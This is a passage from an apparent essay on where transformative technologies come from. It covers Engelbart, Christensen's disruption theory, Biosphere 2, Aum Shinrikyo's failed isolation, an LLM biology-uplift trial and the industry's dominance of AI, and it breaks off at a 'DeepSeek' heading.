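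The team would also get most of its progress from outside. If it creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work will speed it up by 0.5 per cent. Engelbart, for example, had to buy his chips and electricity, which his tools could not improve. Yudkowsky did not think it would have been enough for Engelbart to make them himself.

These figures are illustrations, and neither man had measurements of what the team's tools did for it. Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. The two explanations lead to different predictions about machines. If useful tools always need a large community of users, a small group of artificial researchers would need one too. If Engelbart's team was limited because its tools left human brains unchanged, software that did the researchers' thinking might escape that limit. Engelbart's case can't settle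 this, because he had no such software.

Engelbart felt he had failed. According to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*, when somebody asked him in 2010 how much of his vision others had put into practice, he answered, half-joking, "3.6%".

### Christensen and the disk drives

Digital Equipment's managers saw no use for a home computer, though they were not stupid or lazy. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that good companies can lose their markets precisely because they listen to their best customers. In his theory, managers may never see a profit worth pursuing in the new technology, whereas Arrow's replacement effect concerns the existing profits that a company would lose by adopting it.

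Christensen called an innovation "sustaining" if it improves a product in ways that existing customers value, even if it is a major breakthrough. A disruptive innovation starts out worse by those standards but is cheaper, smaller or more convenient. It appeals first to people at the bottom of the market or those who have never bought such a product. Meanwhile the leading companies keep improving their products beyond what many customers need. Eventually the newcomer's product becomes good enough for those customers, and they switch to it.

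Most of his evidence came from makers of hard disk drives, whose history he had told in *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993). In 1981 companies that made 8-inch drives for minicomputers faced a new 5.25-inch drive. *The Innovator's Dilemma* compares the two:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
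| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Minicomputer makers had no reason to want the smaller drive, which was slower and held less. But it fitted into a desktop computer, and the early buyers of those could manage with 10 megabytes. As the smaller drives improved, minicomputer makers began to use them too, and by then it was too late for many of the old drive suppliers to recover.

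According to Christensen's book, engineers at established companies had often built the first versions of such drives, but their managers dropped them when the main customers showed no interest. His theory is therefore mainly about who brings a technology into large-scale use, rather than who invents it. It also doesn't imply that newcomers usually win. Only 6 per cent of the companies that entered the disk-drive industry to compete head-on with better products succeeded, according to *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015).

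Christensen advised established companies to pursue a disruptive product through a separate division. IBM's unit in Florida is a good example, although IBM later lost the personal computer market despite entering it in time.

### A test of 77 cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation on 77 examples from his first two books on the subject. They divided the theory into four elements and asked at least one expert on each case whether the elements were present. They published the results in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015).

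| Element | Cases that had it |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| The companies could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| They floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

Most of the failures came from the second element, which only 17 cases had. The other 60 would have failed the test even if they had fitted the theory in every other respect. One expert, asked whether surgery had gone beyond what patients needed, wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death". Seven cases had all four elements, not many more than the four or five expected if the elements had been scattered among the cases at random. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, pointed out that the sample should have favoured Christensen, who had picked the examples himself.

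King and Baatartogtokh suggested other reasons why established companies lose. Some have pension and labour costs that new companies do not. In at least 30 per cent of the cases, the established companies were outnumbered. Suppose five old companies and 200 new ones are all looking for the best way to sell online, and each has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. On average, the new companies will produce 40 times as many successes without being any better at the job. Amateurs may have beaten funded programmes to powered flight for the same reason.

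Critics of the test had reasonable complaints. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (with Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. (King gives the number as 82.) With so few, most verdicts must rest on one person's judgement. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) accepted the finding of little support but remarked that the test took the theory very literally.

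The second element may also be an unfair test of some cases. In *Disruptive Innovation* (2018), Christensen, McDonald and colleagues class the early personal computer as a product that created a new market. Its first buyers had never owned a computer, so it hardly mattered whether minicomputers were better than their owners needed. But Christensen wrote in 2003 that improvement "almost always" outruns what customers can use, so King and Baatartogtokh could fairly judge his theory by that claim.

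Christensen defended his theory by saying that people misuse the word "disruption". He and his co-authors argued in 2015 that Uber was transforming the taxi business without disrupting it, because it began with ordinary taxi customers and offered them a better service. They also wrote that disruptive companies often fail, and that these failures don't count against the theory. This makes the theory more precise but harder to test, since an example that doesn't fit can always be reclassified as something the theory doesn't cover. For instance, Christensen had expected the iPhone to do poorly, and later explained that it had disrupted laptops instead of other phones.

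Predictions would be better evidence for Christensen's theory. In the 1990s he and Bower criticised disk-drive companies for ignoring 1.8-inch drives. Gary Marks, a manager at one of the companies, disagreed publicly and turned out to be right, because larger drives kept the market. Christensen and colleagues report that predictions made in 2004 about six industries came true in four. They also describe an experiment in which business students guessed from disguised plans which of Intel's new ventures would survive, and did significantly better after a short lesson in the theory. King thinks the Intel results may show only that companies are better at improving what they already make. The theory seems useful for warning managers but poor at predicting which companies will fail.

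### Disrupted companies and changed societies

People who cite Christensen in arguments about transformative technology often equate it with disruptive innovation. *Case Article—Seagate–Quantum* quotes Christensen and Raynor's 2003 warning not to confuse "disruptive" with "breakthrough". When 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch ones, several large manufacturers lost their positions, but most computer users barely noticed. The jet engine changed how far ordinary people travel, but by Christensen's definition it was mostly a sustaining innovation, because it gave the most demanding customers more speed. Under his theory, we would expect established companies to do well with such a product, as Rolls-Royce and General Electric did.

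The personal computer disrupted companies faster than it changed how people live and work. By 1987, companies that copied IBM's design had taken much of its market. That year, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Only about 8 per cent of American households owned a computer in 1984, and the share did not pass half until 2000.

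## Biosphere 2 and Aum Shinrikyo as isolated groups

The inventors of the aeroplane, Bitcoin and the home computer all relied on other people's parts and ideas. Groups that work in isolation are rarer, because few with enough money to develop anything want to cut themselves off. Two well-funded groups that did were Biosphere 2, which sealed eight volunteers in a giant greenhouse in Arizona, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that secretly made weapons and murdered people with them. Both ran into trouble partly because of their isolation.

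### Two years under glass

A group led by John Allen built Biosphere 2 between 1987 and 1991 as a model for settlements in space. They counted the Earth as Biosphere 1. Ed Bass, heir to a Texas oil fortune, paid most of the cost, which came to more than $150 million. The building had a farm, a rainforest, a desert and a small ocean with a coral reef under 1.27 hectares of glass and steel. Four men and four women went in on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years.

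The Biosphere 2 crew could not bring in food, water or air, but they had telephones and electricity from generators outside. Hanson had expected space colonies to face similar limits. The builders had been much less isolated than the crew, since they bought their materials in the ordinary way and took advice from botanists and marine scientists at established institutions.

The oxygen level inside Biosphere 2 fell from about 21 per cent to about 14 per cent by January 1993, roughly what a person gets at 4,000 metres. The crew were exhausted and slept badly. The managers then had oxygen pumped in from outside, which ended any claim that the system could support itself.

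Nobody inside could explain the loss of oxygen at first. Wallace Broecker, a geochemist at Columbia University, knew the project mainly from newspaper stories, most of them critical, when he was asked to discuss the problem with Allen. In *The Biosphere and Me*, Broecker (1996) recalls being too curious to refuse. The project's engineers had already ruled out leakage as the explanation. Dempster (1993), in *Biosphere 2*, reported that tests had confirmed little leakage, so the cause had to be inside.

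Biosphere 2 exchanged less than a tenth of its air with the outside each year. Its oxygen was falling by about 5 percentage points a year, which the crew might never have noticed in a leakier building. If the building had exchanged all its air once a month, fresh air would have balanced the loss after a drop of only about 0.4 points (5 ÷ 12).

Microbes in the soil were using up the oxygen. The designers had used soil rich in compost so that it would stay fertile for years, and as the microbes broke the compost down, they consumed oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. They also gave off about as much carbon dioxide, which should have built up to a dangerous 7 per cent or so of the air but stayed below 1 per cent. Jeff Severinghaus, a student of Broecker's, used carbon isotopes to trace the missing gas to the building's bare concrete, which had absorbed it and turned it into calcium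 carbonate, trapping the oxygen in the walls.

The crew was also short of food. They grew roughly four-fifths of what they ate, and much of the rest came from crops harvested in the building before they moved in. The building's frame blocked a lot of sunlight, the winters were unusually cloudy, and pests attacked the crops. In the first six months, the men's average weight fell from 74 to 62 kilograms and the women's from 61 to 54. Most of the pollinating insects died out, while ants and cockroaches thrived.

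Reporters criticized the managers' secrecy more than the crew's hunger. The managers had not announced that the building contained a machine for removing carbon dioxide. Early on, a crew member left for a few hours to have surgery on an injured finger and came back with a bag of supplies. These things mattered mainly because the project had promised the public a sealed experiment.

Biosphere 2 still contributed to science. Roy Walford, the crew's doctor, had studied low-calorie diets in mice, and the mission let him observe the effects of such a diet on eight people. Their blood pressure and cholesterol fell sharply. In 1994, after workers had sealed the concrete, a second crew of seven moved in. They needed no extra oxygen and grew enough food, though a dispute over the project's management cut their stay to about six months. So the first mission's failure was partly due to a design error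 that the builders could correct once they understood it.

Probably the most important research came later, when the building was no longer sealed and Columbia University was running it. Chris Langdon and his colleagues changed the chemistry of the artificial ocean and found that extra carbon dioxide slowed coral growth. This was among the first evidence of the effect from a whole reef community, and it is relevant to the future of real reefs. The University of Arizona now owns the building and still uses it for research.

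Biosphere 2 was a fair test of whether eight people could live without outside supplies, but only an indirect test of whether an enclave can invent things. The crew had less time for research because they spent much of it growing food and keeping the machinery running, which other people do for an engineer in an ordinary laboratory. The experiment also suggests that a connection to the outside protects people from their own mistakes. For example, a greenhouse with an open window can have the wrong soil for years without harming anyone, because fresh air comes in.

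### Aum Shinrikyo's money and members

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s as a yoga school. He came to preach that the world was about to end and that only his followers would survive. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the sect's membership at 40,000 to 60,000, mostly in Russia, and cited a Japanese government estimate of over 100 billion yen in assets, or about $1 billion. Followers handed over their savings and homes. The sect also sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a bottle and ran noodle shops and a computer retailer.

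Aum Shinrikyo attracted many young scientists. Its senior members included a physicist from Kobe Steel's research department, a heart specialist, and an engineer who had worked for Japan's space agency. The chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, reportedly joined because the sect had better laboratories than his university. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, organised his followers like a government in waiting, and his "ministry of science and technology" had more than 300 people.

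Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Asahara had hoped to start a war that would destroy the existing order, but police arrested him and most of the other leaders within months. The sect's attempts to make biological weapons failed completely.

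*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed account of the weapons programme. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them in prison. These men had reasons to play down their own part and were recalling events from more than ten years earlier. The study warns that gaps and uncertainties remain even in hindsight.

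### Secrecy, loyalty and missing skills

Aum had access to suppliers but was isolated from experts who might have told it what it was doing wrong. According to Japanese press reports cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, it had paid foreign companies over $400 million in three years, mostly for computers and parts. But because it was planning mass murder, it could not send a draft to a journal or call a professor, as the managers of Biosphere 2 could when their oxygen ran low.

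The leaders kept the programme secret by doing most of the important work themselves. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints one of the study's main observations, that this secrecy "significantly limited access to the skill sets available for weapons development". The sect had tens of thousands of members, but could tell very few of them what it needed. It also failed to recruit experienced weapons scientists in Russia, even though it had more followers there than in Japan and the collapse of the Soviet Union had left many scientists short of money.

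Asahara gave important jobs to people he trusted, who were not always those best able to do them. Seiichi Endo, the head of the biological work, had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one he needed. Danzig said that such work takes "a hands-on feel", which a scientist gets from practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. Tsuchiya's training was much closer to his task, which probably helps explain why the chemical programme got further.

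Asahara did not get honest reports either. CNAS recounts that his lieutenants often exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please him. The sect persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected to its violence, and anyone who had seen this would have been slow to report a failed experiment. The Wrights and the scientists at Los Alamos, by contrast, argued constantly about their designs.

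Since the sect could not ask outsiders for knowledge, it tried to steal it. Members broke into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plant to look for documents on tanks and artillery, and into a laser laboratory belonging to the electronics company NEC. But documents leave out much of what their writers know, and the sect could not ask those writers questions. The sect also planned to make about 1,000 copies of a Russian assault rifle and assigned more than 100 members to the project. Police found parts and some finished guns. The Senate investigators judged the whole attempt to prepare for conventional war "basically unsuccessful", even though rifles are a very old technology that many factories make.

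Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame the sect's difficulties in developing weapons on fantastical thinking, limits imposed by its ideology, and capricious leadership. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, goes further and suggests that cults may be the organisations least suited to such work, because a paranoid and violent atmosphere harms scientific judgement. If so, the atmosphere that allows a sect to plan an atrocity in secret also makes it worse at the science.

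This explanation can't be complete, because the same leader and the same secrecy produced one programme that failed and another that killed people. The difficulty of the task must have mattered as well. Governments also struggled with biological weapons. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over about sixty years and got much less than it wanted, while Aum spent perhaps $10 million over six. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that problems with sharing knowledge held back large state programmes as well as small ones, and that secrecy makes these problems worse because people can't talk freely. On that view, Aum shared its main handicap with secret government laboratories. GCHQ's cryptographers had a milder form of it, because nobody outside could improve on their idea.

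The Danzig study does not treat Aum's failures as reassuring. The sect had accidents and wasted money on bizarre ideas, but it kept trying, and some of its attempts eventually worked. Japanese police gave it time. They had evidence that it was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned this, according to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes. The sect shelved its weapons programmes several times when the police acted or it expected them to. It carried out the subway attack after members of the armed forces had warned it of a coming raid. CNAS (2011) compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless "but some chambers are loaded".

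### How many groups nobody knows about

We can't infer from two cases how often isolated groups succeed, just as we couldn't infer from two failed government projects how well institutions would do at powered flight. These two cases weren't chosen at random, either. Biosphere 2 is famous because it invited the world's press, and Aum because it attacked a subway. Both groups also attempted unusually hard tasks.

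A group that succeeded and kept quiet would not appear in the record. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, is careful to call the sect's programme the most extensive by a non-state group "unearthed to date". Other groups may have given up before anyone noticed, or may have a working technology they have never used. GCHQ hid public-key cryptography for more than twenty years, and a disciplined private group might do the same.

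But a group can't easily hide a technology that is changing how a whole economy or war works. It could hide only the technology's origin, as Nakamoto did. So a secret enclave may well have reached the first or second stage without anyone knowing. One is much less likely to have reached large-scale use, because that takes customers, suppliers or soldiers, and some of them would talk.

### The argument that small groups are becoming more dangerous

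Aum's failures date from the early 1990s, and some people think a similar group would do much better now. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an influential version of this argument in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials, large installations and protected information. He thought that using genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could do damage that only states had been able to do before. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether.

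Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the argument more precise in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but nobody can rule out a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that this was impossible, and it was largely luck that a bomb requires uranium-235 or plutonium, which are scarce.

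Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that are strongly disapproved of, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and motives vary widely, with a few people who would welcome destruction. Bostrom thought the hypothesis plausible enough to make people reconsider their objections to much heavier surveillance and stronger global government, though he didn't claim to have proved it.

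Much of the argument depends on how many people can make a weapon of mass destruction. Suppose one person in ten million would use one if they could. If only 1,000 people can make one, the chance that they include such a person is about one in 10,000. If 100 million people can, they will include about ten. A technology that gets cheaper can therefore become far more dangerous even if no one becomes more violent.

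Some costs have fallen. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and well under $1,000 twenty years later. Robert Bradbury expected such a trend in 1999, when he predicted basement laboratories. But cheap equipment and published papers don't provide practice or honest colleagues, which Aum lacked more than money. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment showed what a few trained people could do on paper, but they did not have to build anything.

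Joy and Bostrom were also mostly describing how dangerous technologies spread, rather than where they originate. Aum was trying to reproduce weapons that governments had developed decades earlier. If their argument is right, small groups are a serious worry because one may do enormous harm with a technology that universities and companies invented. But the argument gives only weak reason to expect the next transformative technology to come from a small group.

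### A laboratory trial with novices

AI might supply some of the missing expertise, since a secretive group can consult a chatbot without recruiting an expert. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants had five tasks, which together served as a harmless stand-in for making a virus. They had no instructors or written protocols and had to work out which materials to use.

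Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The judges did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible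 with either a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is the kind of knowledge Danzig thought Aum lacked. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to spot them. By the end, the people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

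The result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

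The trial differed from a real plot in other ways. The participants did not have to find a laboratory or obtain materials, which made their task easier. But they worked alone, four hours a day for two months, while Aum's members worked in teams for years. Many of Aum's members also had scientific training, and trained people are better at asking an AI model useful questions and rejecting bad answers. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what a group like Aum could do with AI.

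The models have also improved much since then, and their developers sound more worried. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, which tested older models on beginners. Anthropic was judging its own product, not running a randomised experiment, but its judgement concerns people with money and skills, as Aum's leaders had. If such people can now get competent advice without telling anyone what they are doing, secrecy will hinder them less than it hindered Aum.

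## Who made the advances in artificial intelligence

The biology trial tested models from three young developers. OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and Google DeepMind grew partly out of a London start-up founded in 2010. But all three built on methods that universities and large companies had published, and came to rely on large companies for money and computers.

### AlexNet

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Around 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the laboratory of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, designed a layered network for recognising shapes. In 1989 Yann LeCun trained a similar one at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits. By 2012 most researchers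 in computer vision had moved on to other methods.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in an annual contest for recognising photographs. Each program had five guesses at what a photograph showed, and it made an error if none of them was right. The Toronto entry, later known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. (The entry averaged the guesses of several networks. A single network got about 18 per cent wrong.)

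*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards, which gamers could buy for about $500 each. Krizhevsky kept the computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Graphics cards draw scenes by doing many small calculations at once, and neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic.

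The Toronto group could test an idea nearly as cheaply as the Wright brothers, but it belonged to an established institution. Hinton was a professor whose research relied on public grants, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had supported a small programme on neural networks since 2004, when few other funders were interested. The photographs came from ImageNet, a free collection that Fei-Fei Li had started at Princeton. About 49,000 people labelled its pictures online for small payments. The US National Science Foundation and several technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, funded the researchers who built it.

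Hinton and his two students then formed a company with no product and no other staff, and auctioned it in December 2012. DeepMind bid against Google, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu, but it could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Google won with a bid of $44 million.

### Why DeepMind and OpenAI took large companies' money

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had trouble finding investors for a company that planned to build general AI and had nothing to sell. Hassabis and Legg met one of their first backers, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute organised. In 2013 DeepMind demonstrated a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen, and in January 2014 Google bought the company for a reported £400 million.

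DeepMind became a protected unit inside Google. It produced AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year.

OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. They set it up as a non-profit in December 2015 and announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on rented computers, while DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million. Elon Musk, a founder who had left the board, wrote to his former colleagues in December 2018 that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment and pay investors limited profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and a reported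 $10 billion more in 2023, much of it as computing.

They needed so much because training costs rise with both the size of a network and the amount it reads:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, every parameter is used in about two calculations when the network makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI finished in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. At 100 trillion useful calculations a second, one chip would have needed a century to do this, and a thousand chips would have needed about five weeks. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the number of calculations.

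Neural networks mostly improved when enlarged, unlike Langley's aeroplane, which broke because its spars couldn't carry the extra weight. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a language model's errors fell smoothly as its size, data and compute increased together. A company with more money therefore had a fairly dependable way to build a better model. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of more than 300,000 in a decade, doubling roughly every six and a half months. Over the same period, universities' share of these experiments fell steadily.

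### The transformer and ChatGPT

Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the kind of network that made large language models possible. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, so a chip had to finish one word before starting the next. The transformer, published in June 2017 by eight people working at Google, compares every word in a passage with the others and learns which of them matter. In "the cat that chased the dogs was tired", for example, it can link "was" directly to "cat". A chip can make these comparisons at the same time, so training is much faster. The comparison technique, called attention, came from a university group in Montreal that added it to the older kind of network in 2014.

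OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model in 2018. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which gained an estimated 100 million users in two months. Google had described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had not let the public use either freely. Two of the researchers who developed them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had left Google in frustration to start Character.AI.

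Arrow's replacement effect is an obvious explanation. Search advertising brought Google $162 billion in 2022, more than half the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. A search page has room for several advertisements, while a chatbot gives one answer. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in early 2023 that such an answer probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Microsoft had only a small share of the search market, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the *Financial Times* that Google's position was different because "they have to defend it all". Google had also been quick to use transformers where they helped its existing business, adding one to its search engine in 2019.

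But companies without search profits were cautious too. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a model for scientific text called Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT came out, and withdrew the public version after three days because the model wrote convincing nonsense. Anthropic, which had almost no revenue to protect, had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly from fear of starting a race. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because people trusted Google's answers. His explanation is convenient for Google, but the Meta and Anthropic cases make it believable.

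The replacement effect also requires managers to know roughly what the new product is worth. OpenAI's own staff expected little from ChatGPT, which they called a research preview, and were surprised by its success. So Google's managers could hardly have compared the value of such a product precisely with their search profits.

The replacement effect probably made Google slower, but it might well have waited anyway. Gilbert and Newbery's reply to Arrow better describes what followed. Once a competitor threatened its old profits, Google gained nothing by waiting, and it announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. It had the staff, the data and its own AI chips, and within about two years its models were again among the best. Its search revenue rose to $198 billion in 2024. A newcomer had been first to bring the technology into large-scale use, but it had not displaced Google.

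### Industry's share of leading models

These cases are part of a wider shift of AI research into industry. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies made 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a later finding by Ahmed that companies made all ten of the largest models in 2023.

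Industry has overtaken universities in producing the best-performing models as well as the largest. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) covers 173 notable models in language and vision. Universities produced most of the leading ones around 2012, the year of AlexNet, but in 2022 industry teams produced 25 and university teams two.

Universities train few large-scale models, in large part because they lack compute. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), teams made up entirely of company researchers trained about 81 per cent of such models in 2022. The largest model of its type from a university-led team, which analysed proteins, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1 per cent of the compute used for industry's largest model. Universities also lack engineers who know how to keep thousands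 of chips working together, so a grant for hardware would solve only part of the problem.

The newest figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a list of notable models kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Of 95 such models in 2025, companies made 87, universities made one, and companies and universities jointly made five. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, partly for their performance and citations, so the list is selective and would probably miss a small academic advance that becomes important ten years later.

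"Industry" also includes start-ups as well as established firms. The AI Index gives counts for the most productive organisations, and sorting its companies by what they did before gives a different picture:

| Companies started to develop AI | Notable models, 2025 | Companies with an older business | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | Google | 12 |
| Anthropic | 7 | Alibaba | 11 |
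| xAI | 5 | LG | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | ByteDance | 3 |
| Moonshot | 3 | Meta | 3 |
| Z.ai | 3 | Nvidia | 2 |
| MiniMax | 2 | Baidu | 1 |
| | | Ant Group | 1 |
| **Total** | **43** | **Total** | **37** |

The newcomers are slightly ahead, and Google's 12 include the work of DeepMind, which began as a newcomer. Counting all companies as established institutions would hide the newcomers' contribution, as the patent data on "organisations" did.

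Companies have also become less willing to share what they learn. Stanford HAI found that the developers of 80 of the 95 models did not release their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or the amount of training data for several of their most expensive models. OpenAI was able to build on the transformer because Google published it in 2017. Outsiders today can read much less about how the best systems work, although they can still study open-weight models.

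### What it costs to enter

Training a leading model cost a few million dollars in 2020. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million, and Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost roughly half a billion. These figures cover only one or a few successful training runs. A developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts, staff and the computers that run the model for customers.

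Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, show the whole cost for one company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. Since the end of 2025 it had also promised to spend $417 billion under agreements lasting up to twenty years, and it must make many of those payments even if it doesn't use the computers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi, puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

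Anthropic's headline loss is a misleading measure of its expenses. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could exchange for shares rose in value with the company. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. By thezvi's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

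No institution directs Anthropic, but it couldn't operate without a few much older companies. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $23 billion. It rents computers from both of them and from Microsoft. All three sell its models to their own customers, which brought in 48 per cent of its revenue, and offer competing models. In this position, Anthropic resembles Schumpeter's newcomer, who had to rely on bankers. It no longer depends only on such investors. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November.

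The companies that own the data centres spend even more. After reporting first-quarter results, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures compiled by the *Financial Times*. That was 77 per cent more than in 2025 and roughly twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Some of the money is for things other than AI, and much of the rest is for serving customers rather than training new models.

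Data centres also need electricity. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand. A newcomer with enough money can sometimes get around a shortage. In 2024 Musk's company xAI, then about a year old, installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days and ran gas turbines on the site because the local grid could not supply enough power in time.

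No company in the industry is close to self-sufficient. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has thousands of suppliers of its own. This dependence is stronger evidence for Hanson's 1999 argument than any he had at the time. An isolated enclave would have to reproduce the whole supply chain or stockpile chips before withdrawing.

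### DeepSeek

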